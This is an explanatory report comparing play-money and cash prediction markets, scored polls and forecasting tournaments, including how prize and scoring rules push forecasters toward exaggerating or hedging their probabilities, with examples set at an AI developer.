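A person who knows nothing about a question can decline to bet on it. One reader pointed out to Sumner that someone who knows he has no special information might stay out of the first of his two markets but guess at random in the second, and thought this might matter. If so, cash should reduce guessing.

Many people bet badly even with their own money at stake. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that people who made only one trade paid an average of 44 cents for contracts on the presidential race, and 27.5% of those contracts paid out. That payout rate mainly reflects one election result, since most of their money was on Kamala Harris, so the direction of their bets is better evidence of how they chose. Among one-time traders, money from more Republican areas was about seven percentage points more likely to be bet on Republicans than money from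 more Democratic areas. Among people with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume, that gap disappeared.

Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produced Polymarket's accuracy, while the majority's losses paid for it.

Cash did not keep uninformed traders out, but their losses give skilled traders a reason to stay. A play-money site can't offer that income, so it has to find a sponsor for prizes or attract people who enjoy forecasting, who may be a better crowd to start with. In a comment that Sumner reproduced on Econlib, Servan-Schreiber wrote that Hypermind's design aims to attract and keep only the most dedicated forecasters.

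### How much each opinion counts

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, asked what happens to a market's price as its traders win and lose money over a long series of questions. Their traders follow the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. If the price is *m*, a trader who believes a higher probability *p* stakes this share of her wealth on the event:

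(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

A trader who thinks the probability is lower stakes (*m* − *p*) / *m* against the event. These traders behave exactly like the cautious ones in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, so the price is again the average belief weighted by wealth.

Take two traders with $100 each, an optimist who believes 80% and a pessimist who believes 40%. The price is 0.60. The optimist stakes half her money, $50, which buys about 83 contracts. The pessimist stakes a third of his, $33, on the other side at 40 cents a contract, which also comes to about 83. If the event happens, the optimist has $133 and the pessimist has $67. If they hold the same beliefs about the next question, its price will be

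(133 × 0.8 + 67 × 0.4) / 200 ≈ 0.67

If the event doesn't happen, the optimist has $50, the pessimist has $150, and the next price is 0.50.

Each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. If the event happens, that ratio is 0.8/0.6 for the optimist and 0.4/0.6 for the pessimist, so the optimist ends up with twice as much money as the pessimist. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, someone who had trusted the two equally should now also trust the optimist twice as much. If eight of ten such events happen, the optimist ends up with about 97% of the money and the price reaches 0.79.

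Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far such a market can fall behind its best trader. They measured error by log loss, the natural logarithm of one divided by the probability given to what happened. Added up over all questions, the market's loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the best trader's starting share of the money. If forty traders start with equal money, the limit is ln 40, or about 3.7. Over 100 questions that is 0.037 per question, so on average the market gives at least 96% as much probability to what happens as its best trader does. The proof works because no trader can ever own more than all the money in the market.

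An unequal start does little harm under these rules. If the best of the forty began with a four-hundredth of the money instead of a fortieth, the limit would rise only from 3.7 to 6.0, and the market would still catch up. But the rules assume that nobody adds or withdraws money, and people do both in a cash market. A bad forecaster with a high salary can deposit more after losing, and a good forecaster may withdraw her winnings to pay the rent. If the manager opened a cash market in her office, the research director could keep outbidding the new hire for years, regardless of their records.

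Wealth tracks past accuracy more closely on a site where nobody can buy the currency, as Servan-Schreiber argues. Refills of play money weaken this connection, as deposits do in a cash market. If the site tops the pessimist back up from 67 to 100 after his loss, the next price is 0.63 instead of 0.67, so the refill undoes more than half of the adjustment in price that followed his loss. NewsFutures gave currency to traders who ran low and Manifold sells it, while Hypermind does neither.

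There is little evidence that this kind of learning improves real forecasts. Gruca and colleagues found no significant sign of it on the Hollywood Stock Exchange. Real traders also change their minds and often bet less than the Kelly rule recommends. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price was still swinging with recent results after 150 rounds.

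### Position caps and trading volume

A position cap limits how much one trader may stake, which makes a cash market less sensitive to traders' wealth. In the 2024 election, PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract, while Kalshi and Polymarket had no comparable limit. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on these three sites and the Iowa Electronic Markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets favored the outcome that occurred, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of those on Polymarket, which had the most money.

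A site scores worse on that measure if it lists hard questions. If every favorite on a site trades at 67 cents and the prices are perfectly calibrated, the site will get 67% of its markets right. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed more niche questions, such as a candidate's exact margin of victory or whether he would say a certain word in a speech. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, but PredictIt remained more accurate than both. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, finds the pattern consistent with caps helping, but warns that the sites differ in too many other ways to prove it.

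In Crane and Strumpf's study, the markets without caps had better Brier scores for the national race. PredictIt and Kalshi differed little on the other contracts they both listed, scored on the same days. PredictIt scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 to 0.117 in two Senate races. Comparing matched contracts is fairer than counting correct favorites across different lists of questions, but this comparison covers only four races in one election. Neither study settles whether caps help or hurt, and the gap on matched contracts is too small to matter much to someone reading the prices.

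If cash improves forecasts, markets with more trading should be more accurate, but the evidence for this is mixed. Schwarz, in Asterisk, compared similar markets on the same site, using Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and leaving out categories that he judged could never be useful. He took each market's price 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, he found no statistically significant relationship. Clinton and Huang found that more heavily traded markets were no more accurate after accounting for the type of question.

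Schwarz suggests that the busiest markets may be on entertaining topics that attract poorly informed bettors. He adds that a market can have high volume but few traders if each bets thousands of dollars. Neither point explains why long markets would be different. Careful traders may usually avoid long markets because of the wait, so the long markets that do attract money have overcome a problem that short ones don't have.

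### Money locked up for years

A trader pays for a contract today and collects only when the question resolves. Maresca gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when the true probability is 60%. A buyer expects to make 10 cents whether the question resolves tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year grows to about 61 cents with far less risk, so a trader buys the bond and the contract stays underpriced.

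The problem is worse for unlikely events, because anyone betting against them has to put up most of a dollar to win a few cents. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within five years and its contract trades at 15 cents. Someone betting against it puts up 85 cents and expects to get back 95, a gain of 12%, while the bond would pay 22%. Betting against the event beats the bond only if the price is above about 22 cents, and buying the contract beats the bond only if the price is below about 4 cents. Between those prices, nobody who cares only about average returns has a reason to trade. If the question resolves in two years instead, the range narrows to about 5 to 12 cents.

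As a result, prices on distant questions tend to drift toward 50%. Maresca cites a study by Page and Clemen (2013) of more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices there were reasonably well calibrated near resolution but significantly biased far from it, with errors of about 5 to 11 percentage points.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. In the example, 4% annual interest on top of the expected 12% gain would make betting against the event better than buying the bond. This only partly solves the problem, because the sites pay interest on a position's current value. A trader who pays $500 for contracts that then fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. Many traders could also earn more in the stock market.

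When Maresca wrote, no market lasting longer than about a year and a half had both opened and resolved under the new policies, so he tested interest on simulated traders run by language models. He set the true probability himself and gave the traders the same information whether the question resolved in four days or in two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% for four-day questions. The simulated traders had no other use for their money, so the 0.72 points may understate the effect on people. The rise in participation is more useful because it shows that traders who understand the trade-off respond strongly to interest.

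Play money can't buy bonds, so traders on a play-money site give up less while they wait for a question to resolve. A skilled trader who ties up her currency in a question about 2030 still can't use it on next month's questions. The football and film comparisons couldn't show this advantage of play money because their questions resolved within days or weeks, and waiting that long costs a cash trader almost nothing.

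### Where cash has the advantage

Cash should help most when information is expensive. A trader with $30 million on an election can spend $100,000 on private polls for a third of one percent of her stake. Nobody would spend that much for a share of Hypermind's prizes. This may be why Rosenbloom and Notz found that real money did better outside team sports, since information on other subjects is harder to get.

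Large cash markets also seem to reflect news first. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, estimated where new information first appeared in prices across nine betting platforms during the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of it. Anyone can look up those prices, so part of the accuracy of play-money sites may come from research that cash traders paid for. If so, play-money markets would forecast worse without cash markets than the head-to-head comparisons suggest. Copying can't fully explain their accuracy, though, because Manifold's election forecasts differed clearly from the cash markets' in both 2022 and 2024.

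Unlike election bettors, the manager's colleagues can learn most of what they need by reading an evaluation report or asking a coworker, so a modest prize might prompt nearly as much research as a large cash stake.

Markets also give confident people more weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a trader who bets only a quarter of the Kelly amount behaves like someone who has moved their estimate three-quarters of the way to the current price. The market then weights each belief by wealth multiplied by confidence. If the optimist in the earlier example bets the full amount and the pessimist bets a quarter, the price is 0.72 instead of 0.60. This improves the forecast only if the more confident trader is right to be confident. The prospect of losing savings gives people a reason to check before they bet heavily.

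In 2024 one trader put more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) reports that he stood to make almost $50 million, and argues that his bets moved the price toward accuracy. PredictIt's cap would have limited him to $850 per contract. One election can't show whether he knew more than other traders or was lucky, and a rich trader who was just as confident but wrong would have moved the price just as far.

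## Tournaments and scored polls compared with markets

A market produces a price without anyone deciding how much each person's opinion counts, but the organizer of a scored poll has to decide how to combine the forecasts. A plain average, the obvious choice, gives old forecasts the same weight as new ones and the worst forecasters the same weight as the best. Researchers at the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's forecasting tournament, wrote a formula that corrects for both problems.

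### From many answers to one forecast

In the version that Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used, the formula keeps only the most recent fifth of the answers. It gives each remaining forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1, depending on past Brier scores, and raises that weight to the fourth power. It then pushes the weighted average, *p*, away from 50%, a step called extremizing:

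*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

Suppose the manager has collected fifteen answers on whether the model will cross the threshold. The latest three are 70%, 60% and 20%, from people with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Their plain average is 50%. The fourth powers of the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.06, so the weighted average is

(1 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.20) / (1 + 0.41 + 0.06) ≈ 0.65

and extremizing raises it to 0.78. The fourth power matters a great deal here, because it leaves the third person, with half the top weight, only a sixteenth of the best forecaster's influence.

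Extremizing amounts to squaring the odds. Suppose two people start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 65%, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would reach odds of about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, but the two answers still average 65%. Random error also pulls answers toward the middle, because a person who should say 90% has more room to err downward than upward.

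This reasoning fails when everyone has the same evidence. If all forty colleagues say 10% because the research director did, the formula turns 10% into about 1%, as if they had each arrived at 10% independently. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that extremizing can worsen calibration when forecasters share a biased starting point.

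The best settings are also uncertain. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies a similar formula but gives full weight to the latest 72% of forecasts instead of the latest fifth. Dana and colleagues took their settings from other people's forecasts in an earlier season, so they could not tune them to the questions they were scoring. The manager should fix her settings in advance too, because a colleague who wants an on-time launch could otherwise argue for whichever cutoff gives the lowest number.

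### The Good Judgment Project's experiment

According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best formulas were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Some questions were easy to get right by this measure, such as whether India or Brazil would become a permanent member of the UN Security Council by March 2015. Comparisons with other forecasters are more informative. The formulas beat the rival research teams by 40% and the plain average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%.

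*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a randomized comparison of prediction polls with markets. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others worked in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The 2,400 volunteers, including the traders, forecast 261 events over two seasons. The experiment did not include superforecasters because the researchers moved them into a separate group after each season.

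In both seasons the market's prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. But when the researchers favored recent answers, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result, the team polls beat the market. Their biggest advantage came at the beginning of long questions. In Scientific American, Atanasov, who led the study, put the reduction in error at 10 to 20%.

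Teamwork may explain much of this lead. *Research summary prediction polling*, a blogger's review of the project's papers, notes that none of the traders worked in teams and puts the gain from teamwork across the project at about 10%. That gain is at least half of the polls' advantage. The traders also had no money at stake. Atanasov acknowledged that the market might have been more accurate with strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders instead of hundreds.

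The project is best known for the claim, repeated by Penn Today, that its superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) traced this claim to a study that compared the analysts' internal prediction market with the project's best formula for combining answers from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. When the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, so much of the 30% seems to come from the formula. The study's researchers picked the formula after seeing the results, although several of their other methods came within 2% of it.

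### Asking traders what they believe

Dana and colleagues compared the two methods using the same people. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions and had to state a probability before placing each order. Volunteers who traded on at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card, however well they did. They also competed for places on a leaderboard and for a chance to become superforecasters.

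The researchers then scored the prices and the stated beliefs. The scores here are half the published ones, to match a Brier scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Plain average of all stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, extremized (the full formula) | 0.105 |
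| Average of market price and full formula | 0.105 |

Dropping old answers and weighting by past accuracy each accounted for nearly half of the improvement from 0.142 to 0.105, and extremizing accounted for about a tenth. An organizer who asks forecasters only once would miss the gain from dropping old answers.

The full formula's score was about 7% better than the market's, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The average of the price and the formula is stronger evidence that asking traders for their beliefs helps. It beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, and a lead that consistent would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The traders' stated beliefs therefore contained information that was missing from the price.

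The experiment doesn't show that a poll can replace a market, because the traders could see the latest price and the best offers when they stated their beliefs. Those beliefs may have been accurate partly because they drew on the market's prices. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* is better evidence on this point, since its poll forecasters and traders were in separate groups.

Stated beliefs helped most when a question was far from resolving. In the first half of the time each question was open, they scored 0.116 to the market's 0.136 (lower is better), and in the second half the market was slightly ahead. Traders' reluctance to tie up currency for months would show up as poor calibration, but calibration accounts for only about a fifth of the early gap. The rest arose because the beliefs better distinguished events that would happen from events that would not.

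Prices also did worse than beliefs when the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell was wide, as it usually is in a thin market. When the researchers simulated asking for beliefs only in the first 30 days of each question, they still got about half the benefit. The manager could therefore add a short poll to the start of each market with little effort.

Unlike these volunteers, her colleagues may have an incentive to misstate their beliefs. Dana and colleagues point out that their forecasters had no such incentive, and warn that simple questions may work badly where people do. If the engineer falsely enters 5% to protect a launch, a formula that weights people by past accuracy would reduce the engineer's weight only after several questions had resolved.

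### Choosing people or choosing a method

The formula gives skilled people more weight, so part of the gain credited to polls comes from selection. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, the later study by Atanasov and colleagues, tried to separate the effect of polling from that of selection, using 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from the tournament's four years. Robin Hanson summarized the results in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

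The group of traders who used Hanson's automated market maker were more accurate than traders in an ordinary auction market, mainly on questions with few traders, and about as accurate as the most elaborate poll. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* had used an ordinary auction, so its market may have lost partly because of the type of market it was.

The choice of people made a larger difference. Forecasts from the most accurate 2% of one year's participants were about 14 to 18% more accurate in later years than forecasts from everyone, whether a market or a poll had identified them. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that two of the researchers, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, founded a company that sells forecasting services, so they have a financial interest in the value of elite forecasters.

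Two percent of forty colleagues is less than one person. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, which no team inside a company is likely to manage. For smaller settings they review other signs of skill, roughly in order of strength:

- accuracy on whatever questions have already resolved
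- closeness to the group's consensus
- habits such as how often a person updates
- scores on tests of reasoning
- expertise, measured by credentials or self-ratings

Since expertise comes last, the manager shouldn't give the research director's forecast extra weight for seniority. Technicalities and colleagues thought expertise might matter more in machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand how models improve, but they were only 40% confident in their suggestion to rely on practitioners.

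A small group of top forecasters doesn't always beat a larger crowd. In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee recalculated the forecasts for yes-or-no questions on the site, including 1,033 with at least 50 forecasters, using only the 5 to 30 people with the best earlier records. These groups never clearly beat the whole crowd, and the groups of five did worse on average than the rest of the crowd.

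Stale forecasts may explain the difference from the Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters worked in teams and kept returning to their questions, while Metaculus' top users were forecasting casually and did not know they would be singled out. If two of five people haven't visited for a month, the group's forecast is out of date. Metaculus' weighted and extremized forecast beat both the elite groups and the whole crowd in most cases. The manager would probably do better to give good forecasters more weight than to exclude everyone else.

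Weighting forecasters or picking an elite group requires someone to decide who forecasts well, and Hanson worries that insiders would capture that power. He recommends open markets for public institutions but is more willing to restrict trading inside a private organization. An AI developer is private, but its staff have a lot to gain or lose from the answers. Setting weights and membership only by published scores would give a manager or her boss less room to exclude an inconvenient colleague.

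The evidence conflicts on whether market prices need extremizing too. Hanson reports that extremizing made prices more accurate in the later study, while Dana and colleagues found no benefit. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, and that the size of the error depends on the topic and on how long remains until the outcome. A reader could correct a price of 70% on an election upward, but the same correction would not suit every market.

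### Markets on scientific replications

Psychologists and economists have also forecast whether published experiments would give the same result when other researchers repeated them. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. Academics first stated probabilities in a survey, then received tokens to trade for about two weeks through an automated market maker. The organizers converted the tokens that traders earned into money, so traders could win money without risking their own.

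Counting any forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of success, the market was right on 75 findings (73%) and the average survey answer on 68 (66%). A gap of this size would arise by chance about 29% of the time. The market's lead was statistically much clearer on mean absolute error (0.384 against 0.423), but forecasters can lower their expected error on that measure by exaggerating, and the market's prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues rounded every survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, so most of the market's lead on this measure came from its more extreme forecasts.

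The survey also lacked most of a poll's usual advantages. People answered before the market opened, and the organizers had no track records to weight their answers by. The survey is more comparable to the plain average in Dana and colleagues' experiment than to the full formula, and like that average, it did somewhat worse than the market.

The market and survey forecasts were both too optimistic. The average price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. A simple rule based on the original study's p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, did as well as the market. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would also have been right on about 75 findings. The manager should compare her own forecasts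 with a similarly simple rule, such as assuming that a test score will keep rising at last year's rate, before she concludes that a market or poll adds information.

About 65% of the improvement in the replication markets' forecasts came within the first hour, and 90% came within the first 69 trades. The academics, who traded small sums, added little after that, so an office market might also need only a week.

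### Reputation, feedback and pay

Most of these forecasters worked for standing and curiosity. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) attributes the effort on such sites mainly to a desire for reputation and prestige, even where there are cash prizes. After each question resolved, Metaculus updated users' reputation scores according to how many points they had earned relative to others, and it used these scores to weight its combined forecast. A good record there gives a user more influence over the forecast, much as accumulated wealth gives a trader more influence over a market price.

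A reputation system can also discourage useful forecasts. People who forecast late in a question's life usually earned fewer points on Metaculus, as the analyst who studied the platform agreed in reply to a reader, so joining late could lower their reputation. If an AI developer used a similar score, a colleague who saw a worrying test result shortly before a question closed would have a reason to keep quiet when she should have a reason to report it. The Good Judgment Project's scoring had a different flaw. On questions that closed as soon as the event happened, it rewarded forecasters for stating probabilities that were too high, according to technicalities and colleagues.

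Evidence that reputation itself improves accuracy is mostly indirect. Superforecasters stayed ahead of their peers in the following year, and their teams did better than their members' individual records predicted. These teams also wrote more and longer comments than other teams and shared the discussion more evenly. But the researchers chose superforecasters for their skill and gave them a title, skilled teammates and a new working group all at once, so the title's contribution is unknown. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, every trader faced the same leaderboard. The results show that a leaderboard and a flat payment are enough for good forecasts, but not what would happen if either were missing.

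The evidence for practice and feedback is stronger. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to training that took less than an hour a year, and the trained forecasters were about 10% more accurate over the whole season. Both groups improved as they continued, and the trained group seemed to improve faster.

Schwarz believes that Metaculus is more accurate than the real-money markets. He told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that he could not prove it because Metaculus' questions are harder, and that Metaculus reacts more slowly to news. His experience gives this opinion some weight, but he is also a former executive of the site.

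Paying such forecasters more might improve their accuracy, but these studies did not vary the pay. Dana and colleagues paid each volunteer $250 for a season, or at most $10 a question. A reader of the Metaculus analysis saw the practical choice as hiring five excellent forecasters at $200 an hour or 200 strangers for very little, and had never seen good data on which is better for a given budget. If those five people each spent an hour on each of 25 questions, they would cost $25,000, enough to pay 100 of Dana and colleagues' volunteers for a season. The Metaculus employee expected payment and personal accountability to make people work harder, which is plausible, but the analysis had no paid forecasters to test it on.

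If the manager has money to spend, the results on stale answers suggest paying people to revise their forecasts. A larger prize for first place would be riskier, because a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating.

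## How the shape of a prize changes the reported probability

Whether a forecaster gains by exaggerating depends on how the organizer turns scores into rewards. Forecasters do best by reporting honestly when each person's reward depends in the right way on their own score, but they may do better by exaggerating when the organizer rewards them by rank.

### Paying everyone by score

Suppose the manager pays each colleague a fixed fee minus *k* dollars times their Brier score on a question. A colleague who believes the probability is *p* but reports *r* will score (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not. The score she expects is

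*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term, which depends only on how uncertain she is. The second term is zero if she reports her belief, and any other report costs her *k*(*r* − *p*)² on average. If *k* is $100, the engineer who believes 20% but says 5% gives up $2.25.

The logarithmic score penalizes a 15-point gap between belief and report more heavily near 0% or 100%, whereas the Brier score penalizes it equally anywhere on the scale. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for saying 5% when one believes 20% is about three times the penalty for saying 65% when one believes 50%. This suits questions about unlikely but dangerous capabilities. However, someone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

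The payment must also be a linear function of the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns against bonuses that start at a threshold. Suppose the manager gives $100 to everyone with a Brier score below 0.10 on a question. A colleague who believes the probability is 60% can't earn the bonus by reporting 60%, because she will score 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If she reports 70%, she will score 0.09 if the event happens, so by her own estimate she has a 60% chance of the bonus.

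Questions that can close early need similar care. Suppose a question runs for ten months but closes as soon as the event happens, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it happens at the end of the first month and no chance after that. If the organizer averages her Brier score only over the months when the question was open, her first forecast makes up her whole score if the event happens and a tenth of it if not. She then gets her best expected score by starting at about 53% instead of 10%. Metaculus prevents this by including the months after an early close in the average, with a score of zero. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a related flaw in a Brier score weighted by participation rate. In one example, exaggerated probabilities had an expected score of 0.182 and honest ones 0.193, where lower is better. With proper weighting, honest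 probabilities scored better, at 0.154 against 0.160. The manager's question about the end of June could also close early, so she should fix the weights before it opens.

### Paying only the winner

Many organizers prefer one large prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, doubt that Netflix's film-rating contest would have attracted as much publicity without a $1 million prize for the best team. A single payment is also easier to administer than hundreds of small ones.

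Now suppose the manager gives $100 to whichever of two colleagues has the better Brier score on one question. One reports 70%, and the other believes the probability is 60%. If the second reports 60%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she reports 75%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has a 60% chance. Exaggerating by 15 points would have lowered her expected payment by $2.25 under the earlier rule with *k* at $100, but here it raises her expected winnings by $20.

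Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied the more general case of a forecaster who earns a proper score but also cares about beating someone else. Such a forecaster typically does best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. Well-calibrated people then look overconfident, and anyone who takes their numbers at face value will be overconfident too. A manager can correct for the exaggeration only by judging how much each person wants to win, which the manager is unlikely to know.

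A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite temptation, to move her reports toward 50%. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which every event has either a 10% or a 90% chance. One forecaster knows which, and the others know nothing and say 50% every time. If she reports the true chances, she beats them only when more than 70% of the events go the way she expects. If she softens her reports to 70% and 30%, she needs only more than 60%. In a contest of twelve questions, softening cuts her chance of losing from about 2.6% to about 0.4%. She probably wins either way, but when she softens, the organizer gets a forecast of 70% for events she knows have a 90% chance.

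Monroe and colleagues prove that the temptation to exaggerate remains however many questions a contest has, although many people believe long contests make forecasters honest. They also find that two forecasters of similar skill report probabilities close to their beliefs when each is unsure what the other will report. They expect the temptation to return when there are several strong rivals, because each forecaster must beat the best of the others.

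Exaggeration works because luck matters so much. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows that every event has a 50% chance with one who says 60% every time. The second still has the better average Brier score about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. With hundreds of contestants, some mediocre forecasters will be that lucky. In the simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous 2019), the winner of a large tournament was less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best forecasters.

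### Exaggeration in real contests

Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* (2023) describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities on 71 questions, mainly for recognition. The winner, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, wrote that he had shaped his answers to maximize his chance of coming first. He thought other entrants underestimated the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and he expected an invasion to affect inflation and asset prices too. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have if each had been asked alone. He expected to have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

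The entry form said entrants had no strategic reason to give anything but honest predictions. The eighth-place entrant, an analyst at a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wrote on his entry that this was false and that he was being overconfident on purpose because the organizer had promised the winner "eternal glory". The plain average of all 508 entries still beat 84% of the entrants, so the exaggerators did not ruin the crowd's forecast.

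Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science contests, runs one each year on the US college basketball tournament. According to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, its statistician Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors in 2017. He modeled the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then simulated the contest 10,000 times to find the entry most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview reproduced in *Wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated his chance of a top-five finish at 15% if he submitted his honest probabilities and 25% if he submitted the optimized ones. Part of the gain may come from his second entry, which the rules allowed.

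Other Kaggle contestants reached the same conclusion. Arfa (2015), who finished 79th of 341 teams, advised people to "gamble more" by adjusting a few games by hand, and noted that most of the top teams had done so, as had most of the bottom teams. In *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, adamwlev points out that predictions close to the average entry lower a contestant's chance of a top-five prize, even when those predictions are the true odds.

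Hedging is easier to spot in MacKay's account of a World Cup contest in his mathematics department in 2010. He was leading with a few games left, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and they turned out to match the bookmakers' almost exactly. The head of department, in second place, had been copying the bookmakers' odds throughout. MacKay won by 0.002, a margin small enough to be luck. He recommends collecting every forecast before the first event, so that nobody can adjust to the standings. This would not stop a forecaster from hedging if she already knows that she is much better than everyone else.

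Most of these accounts come from people who did well and chose to explain how, so they don't show how common the practice is. Titles can create the same temptation as cash. The Good Judgment Project's superforecaster title gave anyone just below the cutoff a reason to gamble.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

An organizer who wants to award a single prize and get honest forecasts has to pick the winner partly at random. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner, without randomness, can always make the honest report strictly better than every other. The events can turn out in only a finite number of ways, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities. Some different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster whose honest report is one of them has no reason to prefer it to the others.

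A simple solution is to give each person lottery tickets in proportion to one minus their Brier score. This works only if the total number of tickets stays fixed. For example, the manager could print 100 tickets per colleague, give 84 to someone with a Brier score of 0.16 and keep the rest. Each extra ticket would then add the same amount to the holder's chance of winning, so people would maximize that chance by reporting the probabilities they believe. However, nobody would get the prize if the manager drew one of her own tickets.

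If the organiser throws her own tickets away so that one of the forecasters always wins, a forecaster can gain by misreporting her belief. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes 50% and faces a rival who is sure to say 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival has no tickets, so the forecaster wins with any report below 100%. If it does happen, a higher report gives her more tickets. Reporting 80% instead of 50% therefore raises her chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

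A prize for the largest balance encourages play-money traders to gamble. A lottery in which each trader's chance of winning is proportional to their balance encourages them to maximize their expected balance, provided that the total amount of currency is fixed. It isn't fixed on sites that sell currency or give more to traders with low balances.

Witkowski and colleagues' event-lottery contest always awards the prize and keeps people honest. With *n* forecasters, person *i* wins with probability

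1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*S*ᵢ − average *S* of the other forecasters)

Here *S* is a score such as one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if they score above the others' average and falls if they score below it. This comparison comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score.

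In the two-person example, the colleague who believes 60% and whose rival reports 70% now wins 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 75%. Honesty gives each forecaster the best chance of winning as long as the score is proper and always lies between 0 and 1, which rules out the logarithmic score. This holds however cautious the forecasters are, and whether or not they think their rivals know more than they do.

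This contest's weakness is that it rewards skill only slightly. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so among forty colleagues even a perfect forecaster wins at most 5% of the time. The engineer who says 5% instead of 20% lowers her chance of winning by 0.0225/40, an expected loss of less than $6 even if the prize is $10,000.

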